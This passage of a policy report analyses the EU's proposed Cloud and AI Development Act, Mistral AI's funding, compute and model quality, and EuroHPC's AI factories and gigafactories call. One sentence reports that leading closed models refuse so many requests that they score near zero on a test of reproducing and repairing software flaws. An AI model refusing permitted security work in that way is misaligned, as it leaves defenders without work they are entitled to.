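Each country where companies are building data centres would have to name at least one "acceleration zone". Authorities would assess the environmental and planning effects of the whole zone and issue a single basic permit, so that each new data centre would need fewer permits of its own. Authorities would have to decide on a complete application within 12 months. Lawmakers will have to fix an inconsistency in the current text, which gives governments six months after entry into force to name the zones, although the Act only starts to apply after a year.

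Permits are only part of the delay. The basic permit does not cover the connection to the electricity grid, and operators in established hubs such as Dublin and Frankfurt can wait years to be connected. The Act asks governments to estimate each zone's electricity needs so that grid companies can plan ahead, but that will not shorten the wait for projects already in the queue.

The zones may help the hyperscalers, the companies Europe is trying to depend on less, because the Act does not reserve them for European providers and the hyperscalers have the most money to build. If every provider tripled its capacity, European providers' share of the market would stay the same. The Act forbids companies from reserving land or power to speculate or to shut out rivals, which should protect smaller providers from the worst abuses, but it does not help them raise capital.

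More American data centres in Europe would still give European customers faster and perhaps cheaper computing, and their accelerators would already be in the EU if Washington restricted exports. But their operators could stop running them, as the sanctions on the Court suggest, and a European provider cannot simply take over servers that depend on another company's software.

Many Europeans are also unsure they want so many data centres. *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (Cattan, 2026) cites a YouGov survey of seven European countries in which 74 to 87 per cent of people wanted a local vote on new data centres and 60 to 80 per cent wanted limits on Big Tech companies owning them. A campaign group paid for the survey, so the wording may have favoured its view, but the majorities are large enough to suggest that local opposition will be an obstacle.

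### Too weak at the bottom

European critics worry most about the lower levels. Open Future estimates that about 70 per cent of public activities would stay at level 1, where an American company can compete on the basis of a self-assessment. It warns that the framework could end up capping sovereignty requirements, because a city that wants a stricter level for its records may find it hard to justify one. The think tank wants governments to allow higher levels for activities outside "public order" and to make using several providers the default.

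The effect on the market may be small even if everything works as the Commission intends. If governments buy a fifth of all cloud services in Europe and reserve a tenth of their spending for levels 3 and 4, 2 per cent of the market would be reserved for European-controlled providers. If all of that spending now goes to American companies, the European share would rise from 15 to 17 per cent. Private companies might follow the public sector's example, as the Commission expects, since the Act lets firms in critical sectors carry out similar assessments. The Commission could later require those firms to do so.

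The Commission replies that the levels must be proportionate, and that most public services do not need the highest ones. There is no good reason to require EU citizenship of everyone who runs a town's swimming-pool bookings. The critics' stronger point is that ordinary work can become critical when it stops everywhere at once, as e-mail did in November 2026. Assessing one activity at a time can easily miss this risk. Requiring a tested backup with a second provider would address it better than moving every town hall to level 3.

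### Discrimination, capability and cost

American industry makes the opposite complaint. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out the position of CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. The European Parliament's research service reports a similar division, with support from several European organisations and objections mostly from outside the EU.

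The Act treats companies differently according to who controls them. The legal justification is an exception in the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement, which allows measures necessary to protect public order. This is convincing for defence or police records, where the risk is specific and a government has assessed it. It would be weaker if governments put routine work at level 3 to help their own industry. The added-value criterion is harder to justify this way, since its stated purpose is to develop a European supply chain. The United States is in a poor position to object to rules for sensitive work, because Amazon runs a separate cloud for American government customers, which only US citizens operate.

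A public body that had to leave AWS for a European cloud would lose some services and have to rebuild what depended on them. It would lose less in AI models, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones and a European cloud can run them. The exceptions for missing services and disproportionate cost should prevent the worst cases, but if buyers use them often, European providers will not get the orders they need to build the missing services.

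Fixed compliance costs also take a larger share of revenue from smaller providers. A yearly audit costing €500,000, for example, would take a tenth of the revenue of a provider with sales of €5 million but only a ten-thousandth of the revenue of one with €5 billion. The smallest European clouds might therefore stay at level 1, where they compete directly with the hyperscalers. Public money for audits, or cheaper audits for services built from already audited components, would reduce this disadvantage.

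Inside Global Tech adds that national governments could choose different levels for the same kind of work. A provider might need level 2 to serve hospitals in one country and level 3 in another. Public bodies might also delay moving to the cloud while they wait for the assessments. The Commission's common method and its power to correct national choices should limit the differences, and a service recognised in one country would be recognised in all of them. The new system would still be less fragmented than the present one, in which France has its own ownership rules and other countries are developing theirs.

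### Washington's position

The American government opposed European sovereignty rules for cloud services well before the Commission published the Act. For years, the US Trade Representative has listed SecNumCloud and the draft EU certificate among foreign trade barriers. In December 2025, it threatened to restrict European service companies, naming SAP, Mistral and others, if the EU did not change its treatment of American technology firms. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had instructed diplomats to argue against foreign data-sovereignty laws.

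The threats are credible because European companies such as SAP earn much of their revenue in the United States. They also strengthen the argument for the Act, since they show that the US government is willing to use trade to influence European rules. Pressure may work best on details that attract little public attention, such as whether auditors accept an American-owned service at level 2. Open Future proposes that an independent board of national authorities keep national decisions consistent, because the Commission also negotiates trade agreements and is more exposed to such pressure. Governments on the board could come under pressure too, but influencing a majority of them at once would be harder.

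### Parliament and the Council

Neither the Parliament nor the Council had settled its position on the Act by early December 2026. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reports that members of the Parliament want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow.

The two members leading the Parliament's work have published a draft with stricter rules than the Commission's. According to Cattan, who welcomes it, public authorities would have to justify choosing closed software, and auditing would be stronger without putting European firms at a disadvantage. The draft would also bring private companies' obligations closer to those of the public sector, which could enlarge the market for sovereign services far more than any change to the levels. It would require consultation with local people before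 governments choose acceleration zones, and require the zones' planners to consider electricity and water supplies.

The draft also weakens the "AI first" principle, under which organisations should consider AI whenever they review how they work. The Commission wanted regional AI centres to promote AI in line with that principle, but the draft would have them promote AI where it is "demonstrably suitable, secure and proportionate". The principle remains in the rules on national strategies, with conditions about energy and water.

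Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings until the end of the year, has produced two sets of amendments, but they are not public. The governments that disagreed over the certificate will have to agree on the Act's ownership rules, although the Act needs only a qualified majority in the Council. If the Act takes as long as the first Chips Act, about 19 months, it would enter into force around January 2028. The first risk assessments would then be due in early 2029, and public bodies that had to change provider could take until early 2030.

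## Mistral AI: a European model company

Rules on competition and public purchasing help European suppliers only if there are European products to buy. For foundation models, the main candidate is Mistral AI, a Paris company that publishes open-weight models and has recently started building its own data centres. Its customers can avoid relying on an American model developer and, if they choose, an American cloud. Mistral still buys its chips from Nvidia and sells partly through Microsoft, and its best model is well behind the leading ones.

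### Founders, owners and customers

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta. Its valuation has risen quickly since then.

| Date | Amount | Main investor or purpose | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (US) | About €240 million |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (US) | About $2 billion |
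| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | General Catalyst (US) | €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) | €11.7 billion |
| March 2026 | $830 million loan | To buy Nvidia GPUs | – |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung (South Korea) | Over €21 billion |

American venture capital firms led Mistral's first three funding rounds. ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, then paid €1.3 billion for about 11 per cent of the company. Samsung's round was the largest share sale ever by a European technology company, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round, and Nvidia, Salesforce and BlackRock also took part. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the Scaleup Europe Fund as the European Commission's fund.

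Mistral did not publish its revenue when it announced the round. In February 2026 Mensch had told the Financial Times that annualised revenue was above $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Anthropic now earns $400 million in little more than two days.

Mistral has more than 125 large business customers, including Airbus, HSBC and ASML. The French shipping group CMA CGM agreed in 2025 to spend €100 million with the company over five years. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* explains that most customers run the models in their own data centres or cloud accounts, so their data need not pass through Mistral.

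### Chips and data centres

Mistral trained its current flagship, Large 4, on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs in its own European data centres. According to *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026), Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 more. The loan comes to about $60,000 per GPU, roughly twice the price of a high-end accelerator, probably because it also pays for servers and networking. Nvidia is also a Mistral shareholder, so some of the money it invests comes back as orders.

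In the earlier estimate of where $100 of AI revenue goes, $29 went to the companies that host the compute, for electricity, buildings and profit, and another $29 went to Nvidia. A laboratory that owns its data centres, as Mistral does, keeps the hosts' share but must pay for the electricity and buildings itself, and it still pays Nvidia.

For digital sovereignty, control matters more than money. Mistral operates its own European service under European law, without relying on another digital company, so an American order to Microsoft or Amazon could not shut it down. If Washington banned chip exports to France, Mistral's installed GPUs would keep working for years, but it could not add to or replace them. Its terms also allow limited data transfers to subcontractors outside the customer's chosen region, which a ministry would want to check.

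Mistral plans to have up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030, 100 times that of the 10-megawatt cluster on which it trained Large 4. That cluster has 3,800 GPUs, so a gigawatt would support about 380,000 at the same power per GPU. At $60,000 each, they would cost about $23 billion, nearly as much as investors' valuation of the company. This estimate is rough, since later chips will use more power and cost more.

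Mistral is selling computing capacity in advance to help finance the expansion. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, CMA CGM and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts as buyers. Such commitments make borrowing easier. But ASML is now a shareholder, a customer and an advance buyer, which resembles the circular spending that FTC staff described in American partnerships.

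### From Microsoft's tenant to its landlord

In February 2024 Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral, gave it access to Azure's computers and began selling its models to Azure customers. The deal annoyed members of the European Parliament, because Mistral had recently lobbied for lighter rules on foundation models in the EU's AI Act, partly by arguing that Europe needed independent developers. Britain's competition authority concluded that the investment was too small to count as a merger.

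The relationship has since partly reversed. In July 2026 Microsoft committed several billion dollars to use part of the GPU capacity Mistral is building in Europe, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal* reports that Microsoft is also adding Mistral's latest models to its business products, and that customers will be able to run them offline.

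Microsoft's money will help build data centres that Mistral might not otherwise afford, and could make Microsoft its largest customer. A hypothetical contract of $3 billion over five years would bring in $600 million a year, more than Mistral's annualised revenue in February. Capacity that Microsoft has reserved is not available to European buyers. If Microsoft left when the contract ended, Mistral would still have to repay what it had borrowed to build the data centres.

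### How good is Large 4?

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. The table gives scores from version 5, published on 27 October 2026. Mistral's score comes from a minor update, 5.0.1, which *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reported on 9 November.

| Model | Developer | Open weights | Score |
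|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Since 4 November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Yes | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Yes | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Yes | 26 |

Large 4 scores less than half as high as the leader and ten points below Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model. It was the best open-weight model from outside China when Mistral released it, but probably remained so for only a month. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Ergo matched a score Anthropic had first reached in June. The lag of three to six months often quoted for open-weight models applies to the best of them, and Mistral is further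 behind.

Its results are better in programming. Mistral reports a score of 48 per cent on an index of coding agents, the same as GLM-5.3, while using 47 per cent fewer tokens per task. It also claimed the lead among open-weight models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, with 41 per cent. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 67 per cent on that test, and Moonshot published the model's weights six days after Mistral's claim.

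Price is another weakness. The preview version cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. The final version uses fewer tokens, which should have narrowed the difference.

### What Mistral spends

By July 2026 Mistral had raised about €3.7 billion, according to 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026). The September round brings the total to about €6.7 billion ($7.7 billion). By comparison, Anthropic spent about $9.8 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

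Training a good model a few months behind the leaders is much cheaper than training a leading one. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) puts the main training run at roughly two months. On 3,800 GPUs, that is about 5.5 million GPU-hours, or $16 million at a hypothetical $3 an hour. This excludes salaries, failed experiments and the subsequent reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. Even if the full cost were ten times as high, it would be a small fraction of the $5 billion to $10 billion that Amodei predicted for the leading models of 2025 and 2026.

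Mistral can afford to keep producing models like Large 4, but not to match the leaders, whose larger budgets also pay for more experiments and the compute to serve more customers.

### Governments as customers and owners

In January 2026 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement that lets its forces, and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Military users need models that work on closed networks and that no foreign company can withdraw, and open weights meet both needs. France's employment agency also uses Mistral's technology, and EU institutions can buy from the Proximus-led group that includes Mistral.

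In November 2025, France and Germany announced plans for a joint framework agreement with Mistral and SAP on AI for public administration. Such agreements set the terms for later orders but usually guarantee little revenue, so a long list of them can make government purchases look larger than they are.

Governments have also become shareholders in Mistral. France holds shares through its public investment bank, Bpifrance, and Belgium through the state-owned bank Belfius, while Luxembourg invested directly in September. These investors may care about more than profit and so be slower to sell. They also benefit if Mistral wins public contracts, which might tempt officials to choose it over a better European rival.

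Public funding is small compared with private spending. In June 2026 the French government announced €655 million for AI, enough to pay Anthropic's compute bill for about a week. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) calls the amount derisory next to American investment. Public orders probably help Mistral less through the money than by reassuring banks and manufacturers that its models are safe to use.

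The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would do little to change this, because its sovereignty levels leave out AI models. Mistral would benefit mainly as an operator of data centres. Even there, its American and Asian shareholders could make it hard to meet the ownership limits of France's SecNumCloud certificate.

### Other European model companies

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was Germany's equivalent of Mistral. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million from a group that included Bosch, SAP and the owner of Lidl, though much of this was research funding rather than equity. Less than a year later its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was no longer enough to sustain a business. The company turned to software that helps public bodies and manufacturers use AI models, including those of other developers. In April 2026 it agreed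 to merge with Cohere, a larger Canadian developer.

In 2024, the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory that trained open models for Nordic languages, for $665 million. AMD wanted Silo AI's engineers to help customers use AMD's chips.

Companies with narrower products have done better than Aleph Alpha, which tried to sell a general model against competitors that could spend far more on improving theirs. Loyalty from German industry did not make up for this gap in spending. DeepL in Cologne sells translation, and Black Forest Labs in Freiburg makes image generators that compete with those of the largest laboratories. A specialised model costs less to train and has fewer rivals.

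### The case for being good enough

Most office and factory work does not need the best model. Last year's models can easily summarise a case file or extract figures from invoices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that both open and closed models are good enough for tasks a skilled person would finish in under eight hours. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Both comparisons rely on the strongest open models, so they support the case for Mistral only in work where its models match them, such as programming.

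For some buyers, continued access matters more than quality. In June 2026, Nolan reports, an American order under export rules forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for almost three weeks. Nobody can withdraw weights that a customer has already downloaded. Open models also help in cybersecurity. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refuse so many requests that they score near zero on a test of reproducing and repairing real software flaws, while Mistral's Large 4 scores 82 per cent.

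An alternative supplier also limits what the leading laboratories can charge. Suppose a hospital values an American model at €100 a month per user and Mistral's at €70, and Mistral charges €20. The hospital would gain €50 by choosing Mistral, so the American company can charge at most €50. If a Chinese open-weight model were worth €75 to the hospital and cost €15, the hospital would gain €60 from it, and the American company could charge at most €40, whether or not Mistral existed. Mistral therefore improves bargaining power mainly for customers who refuse Chinese models, as many defence and government buyers do.

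Amazon's Ergo weakens even this argument, since a European cloud can run it too and Amazon cannot withdraw it. With Mistral, customers also get a supplier in Europe that will maintain the model, adapt it to their data and release the next one.

### Falling behind, a takeover or reselling

The gap may grow. The lead of the best closed model over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12 between two versions of the Artificial Analysis index. Part of the increase reflects the new index, because harder tests spread models further apart. Still, if leading models increasingly speed up the research behind their successors, a company with a weaker model and less compute will improve more slowly. Mensch rejects second place as a strategy. He warned in October that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe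 quitting frontier AI*.

A foreign takeover looks less likely for now. Any hyperscaler could afford Mistral at €21 billion, but France can block non-European investors from taking control of companies in sensitive technologies, including AI. Mistral also wants to go public, which would let its early investors sell without a takeover. The risk would be greater if Mistral ran short of money, because the government might then have to find another buyer if it blocked a non-European one.

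Becoming a reseller is the more realistic risk, and there are early signs of it. Since August, Mistral's platform has offered GLM-5.2, an older model from Z.ai, alongside Mistral's own models. This makes commercial sense and gives customers a Chinese model run by a European company. But if customers come to prefer such models, Mistral's business would mainly be renting out Nvidia's chips, with Microsoft as a large customer. It would still be a European cloud company of some value, but no longer the independent source of models that governments have backed.

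Mistral has so far made its customers less dependent on American cloud and model companies, but Europe as a whole depends on them almost as much as before. Mistral can afford its strategy of staying somewhat behind the best models, and the strategy already works for programming and closed networks. It is unproven for general use, where Large 4 trails both the American leaders and several free Chinese models. A fall in the share of revenue that comes from Mistral's own models would be the best early sign of a turn towards reselling, but Mistral does not publish that figure.

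## AI factories and gigafactories: public computing power

Mistral can afford its own data centres, but few other European developers can. The EU offers the others time on public supercomputers, some of which it has turned into "AI factories" with services for AI companies. In July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories, which would be much larger and mostly privately financed. The existing supercomputers help universities and small firms train models, but they cannot replace a commercial cloud. The gigafactories might do more, although none will open before 2028 and American cloud companies may be among their largest customers.

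### EuroHPC and JUPITER

The EU founded the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) in 2018 to buy supercomputers that few countries could afford alone. More than 30 countries now belong to it, including some outside the EU, such as Norway and Turkey. EuroHPC usually pays up to half the cost of a machine, and the host country pays most of the rest. Each controls computing time in proportion to its payment. EuroHPC owns the machine, while a local research centre runs it. For example, EuroHPC will own an AI supercomputer at the technical university in Vienna, according to EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software* (2026).

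The most powerful of these machines is JUPITER, at Jülich in western Germany. It costs €500 million over six years. EuroHPC pays half, and the German government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia share the rest. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each combining an ordinary processor with a GPU.

EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER ranked fifth in the November 2026 TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It had been fourth a year earlier. Owners submit their machines voluntarily, and most technology companies leave out their AI data centres, so JUPITER would rank considerably lower among all the world's AI computers.

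EuroHPC uses accelerators from AMD as well as Nvidia. LUMI, its large machine in Finland, runs on AMD's, and so will Alice Recoque, a French machine due in 2027 that should match JUPITER's speed. Having two suppliers gives EuroHPC some bargaining power, but both are American.

### How the AI factories work

An AI factory combines a EuroHPC supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help companies use it. There are 19 in 16 countries, at a cost of about €2.6 billion. Another 13 centres, called antennas, give users in places without an AI factory remote access to one. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), small companies and start-ups get this support free.

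University researchers apply for computing time in regular calls, and independent experts compare their proposals. Decisions on the largest requests can take several months. The time is free, but researchers must normally publish their results.

In 2025, EuroHPC introduced a faster route for companies to get computing time. Beginners can request about 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour) and more experienced companies up to 50,000, in both cases for at most three months. EuroHPC aims to answer these requests within a few working days. Larger projects can last up to a year, and EuroHPC aims to decide on them in about two weeks.

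An allowance of 50,000 GPU-hours would run 23 GPUs continuously for three months. That is enough to adapt an existing model to a company's own data, but not to train a large one. Mistral's main training run for Large 4 took about 5.5 million GPU-hours, or 110 times as much.

### What companies have trained

Several companies have used the machines to build their own models. When Mistral released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, EuroHPC's supercomputer in Bologna, as well as the American cloud company CoreWeave. In 2024 the Commission ran a competition and gave the four winning companies 8 million GPU-hours between them. One of them, the Latvian language-technology company Tilde, used its 2 million hours on LUMI to train an open model with 30 billion parameters for European languages. Tilde released it in September 2025.

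These examples show that a small company can train a respectable model on a public machine, but they are the successes, so they are weak evidence about the typical user. The number of hours that EuroHPC allocates is not a good measure either, since a company may use its whole allocation on a project that it then abandons. The number of companies that paid for computing after their free time ended would be more useful. The European Court of Auditors criticised the EU's AI policy for weak coordination in May 2024, but it could not judge the AI factories, because the first ones were not chosen until that December.

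### From four gigafactories to seven

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Each was to have about 100,000 of the latest chips, four times as many as existing public sites, according to Techzine's *EU launches InvestAI*. The Commission wanted European companies to train frontier models there.

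An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, as ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports. They totalled more than €230 billion over three to five years, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence gigafactories reality*. But the proposals were free to submit and non-binding, and by the time the Commission was preparing the formal call, only about ten groups seemed likely to bid.

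The Commission had expected to open that call in early 2026 but did so only on 30 July. During the delay, the number of planned sites grew from four or five to seven while the Commission reduced its own contribution, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). More countries can now hope for a site, but the EU has less money for each, which fits poorly with the original aim of gathering enough chips in one place to train a frontier model.

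### What the EU would pay for

The call covers four medium-sized gigafactories and three large ones, each built in two phases. The figures in the table come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). Computing power is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one H100, an accelerator Nvidia launched in 2022.

| | Each medium site | Each large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
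| Minimum size, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU payment, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU payment, expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion |
| Minimum computing power supply after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |

The specifications require only the three large sites to reach at least 100,000 advanced chips, and only after expansion. Many reports of the launch, including *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026), stated that every site would have at least that many. Because one of the newest chips does the work of several H100s, a site could meet the target with far fewer than 100,000 physical chips.

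Private consortia have to finance and build the sites without EU funding. The EU will then buy computing time from the finished sites for five years, and the participating countries must at least match its payments. This protects taxpayers fairly well, because they owe nothing if a site never opens.

The EU may pay at most 17 per cent of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. This limit is consistent with the advertised total of about €30 billion, since the EU's maximum of €5 billion is 17 per cent of €29.4 billion. Governments would add another €5 billion and private investors the remaining €20 billion.

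Very little of this funding was certain at the launch. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at about €1 billion, which is 3 per cent of the total, or about 7 per cent with matching national money. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not yet agreed. A bank considering a loan to a gigafactory in 2027 can therefore count only on payments for the smaller first phase.

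The public would also get a modest amount of computing. The first phase provides €2 billion of EU and national money over five years, or €400 million a year. At a hypothetical €2 per GPU-hour, that buys 200 million hours a year across all seven sites. JUPITER's 24,000 chips could supply 210 million hours a year running continuously. The public would therefore buy roughly the equivalent of one more JUPITER, for four times JUPITER's budget.

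The comparison is somewhat unfair to the gigafactories, whose prices must also cover software, support and a return for investors. Even so, a government that only wants more computing time for researchers would probably do better to buy another supercomputer. The main justification for the gigafactories is the private investment they are supposed to attract.

### Bids and deadlines

Bids were due on 12 November 2026. Three weeks before then, the Commission had received none and moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids at that point is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies usually submit bids of this size in the last few days.

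The second postponement is more worrying. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not completed the budget procedures needed to commit their share. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) also required bidders to resubmit anything already in the system. Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reports that Spain, for example, had secured only €50 million for the second phase, in which a medium-sized site could need up to €400 million of national money.

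The deadline for the large sites passed on 3 December. EuroHPC had not announced the number of bids in the days that followed, but several groups had already made their plans public:

- Nokia, the Swedish telecoms company Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the Estonian energy-storage company Skeleton want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.
- A Spanish group led by Telefónica, the builder ACS and Banco Santander has chosen Móra la Nova, in Catalonia.
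- Portugal's state development bank is steering a bid for Sines, a port where undersea cables land. The government has offered up to €200 million to buy computing time.

*Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes the northern group's plan. The group cannot spread its chips evenly over the four countries, because the specifications require at least one site of 75,000 H100-equivalents. Portugal and Spain considered a joint bid but had not agreed on one by late October. *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that German investors interested in Sines worry mainly about bureaucracy.

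EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027, and each consortium then has up to 18 months to open its first phase. The large sites could therefore start in the second half of 2028. The medium sites will probably follow some months later because of the extended deadline. Expansion can take another year once the new EU budget funds it, so few sites are likely to reach full size before 2029 or 2030.

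### Seven gigafactories against one company

In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would have computing power equal to almost 600,000 H100s by the end of that year. That is the minimum for all seven gigafactories after expansion.

| Owner or project | H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 2026 |
| Seven gigafactories, first phase | At least 220,000 | Late 2028 or 2029 |
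| Seven gigafactories, full size | At least 600,000 | 2029 or later |
| Meta | Almost 600,000 | End of 2024, as planned |

The gigafactories would therefore reach Meta's 2024 level about five years after Meta did, and Meta has kept buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If Meta's capacity doubled only once a year, it would have 9.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, 16 times as many as all seven gigafactories combined at their full minimum size.

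Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it would invest about $200 billion that year, mostly in data centres and chips. The entire gigafactory programme comes to about $34 billion as converted by DW (2026), or roughly two months of Amazon's planned investment.

These figures understate the gigafactories somewhat, because consortia may build more than the minimum and will use newer chips. Mistral's cluster needs about 2.6 kilowatts for each GPU, so the seven sites' combined minimum of 930 megawatts could supply about 350,000 modern GPUs. If each did the work of three H100s, the sites would have just over a million H100-equivalents. That would be a small fraction of what the largest American companies are likely to own by then. Mistral alone plans a gigawatt by 2030, slightly more than the minimum for all seven sites.

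Europe can benefit from the gigafactories without matching Amazon. Stan reports that they would more than double the EU's AI computing capacity, a large improvement for European users. But by the time they open, private companies will also have added a great deal of capacity in Europe, so the gigafactories' share of the total will be smaller than it looks today.

### What public computing can replace

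Public computing helps most where money is the main obstacle. A university team that needs a million GPU-hours would pay €2 million at €2 an hour, more than most research grants allow, but it pays nothing on JUPITER. A start-up can also use JUPITER for free to test an idea before it has customers or investors.

Public computing power also reduces the risk that a foreign government could order a service to stop. EuroHPC owns JUPITER and a German research centre runs it, so, as with Mistral's data centres, the American government has no company it could instruct to switch the machine off.

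New chips would still have to come from American suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The letters may help with delivery dates, but they do not bind the American government, which decides on export controls.

Public computing also does little to reduce the profits of American chipmakers. If two-thirds of the €30 billion went to Nvidia, about €13 billion of that would be operating profit at its latest margins, more than the EU and national governments together would pay for computing time.

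The AI factories are least useful for companies that already have customers. A chatbot must answer at any hour, but a supercomputer takes jobs from a queue and stops for maintenance. Ten GPUs running continuously use 87,600 GPU-hours a year, more than the 50,000 available through the faster route. EuroHPC's original rules also limited commercial use to a fifth of the EU's time on each machine. A start-up may therefore train its model for free on a public supercomputer and then pay Amazon regularly to run it on AWS.

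The gigafactories are better suited to this work. They must offer direct access to chips, managed software for developers, and ready-made models that customers can use without AI specialists. In the first phase, ready-made models and similar services will make up half of the computing time that public bodies buy from medium-sized sites and 40 per cent of what they buy from large ones. Town halls and small companies could use these services, though the public share of each site will be small.

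Governments would have only a limited claim on the sites in an emergency. If a public body needs many chips at once, for example to train a large model, the operator must give it priority, but only "on a best-efforts basis". A contract guaranteeing a fixed number of chips would be more valuable, but the operator would have to keep those chips idle or interrupt paying customers, and would charge for that.

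### Who will fill the sites?

Public bodies will use only part of each gigafactory, so the operators have to find customers for the rest. EuroHPC estimates that a site costs at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Spread evenly over five years, €4.5 billion is €900 million a year. To cover this, excluding electricity and staff, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents that is busy 90 per cent of the time must earn about €1.14 per H100-equivalent hour sold. At 45 per cent, it must earn €2.28. An operator without enough customers therefore has to charge more, which drives away existing customers.

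Bidders can reduce this risk by signing large customers before they build, and the specifications allow those customers to be hyperscalers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that this is contradictory, because the companies best able to fill the sites are the ones Europe wants to depend on less. Hyperscalers could also run their part of a site independently, and the services they sold from it would not have to meet the EU's sovereignty conditions.

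The Commission can reply that European companies are already buying capacity that Mistral has yet to build. But Microsoft is also a major buyer of that capacity, and a shortage of compute in 2026 does not guarantee customers in 2029.

The purpose of the sites has also become less clear. In September 2026 von der Leyen said that Europe does not need to develop frontier technology to gain the most from it (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*). Companies that adapt and run smaller models need many chips in total, but they rarely need tens of thousands in one building. Smaller sites near their users might serve these companies just as well.

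Allowing hyperscalers as early customers is an acceptable compromise if their share falls over time. The specifications call for bidders to submit a strategy to attract more European users, which leaves much to the operator's goodwill. A preset limit on the share of a site that any one customer may rent, lowered each year, would be a firmer safeguard.

### Who may own and run them

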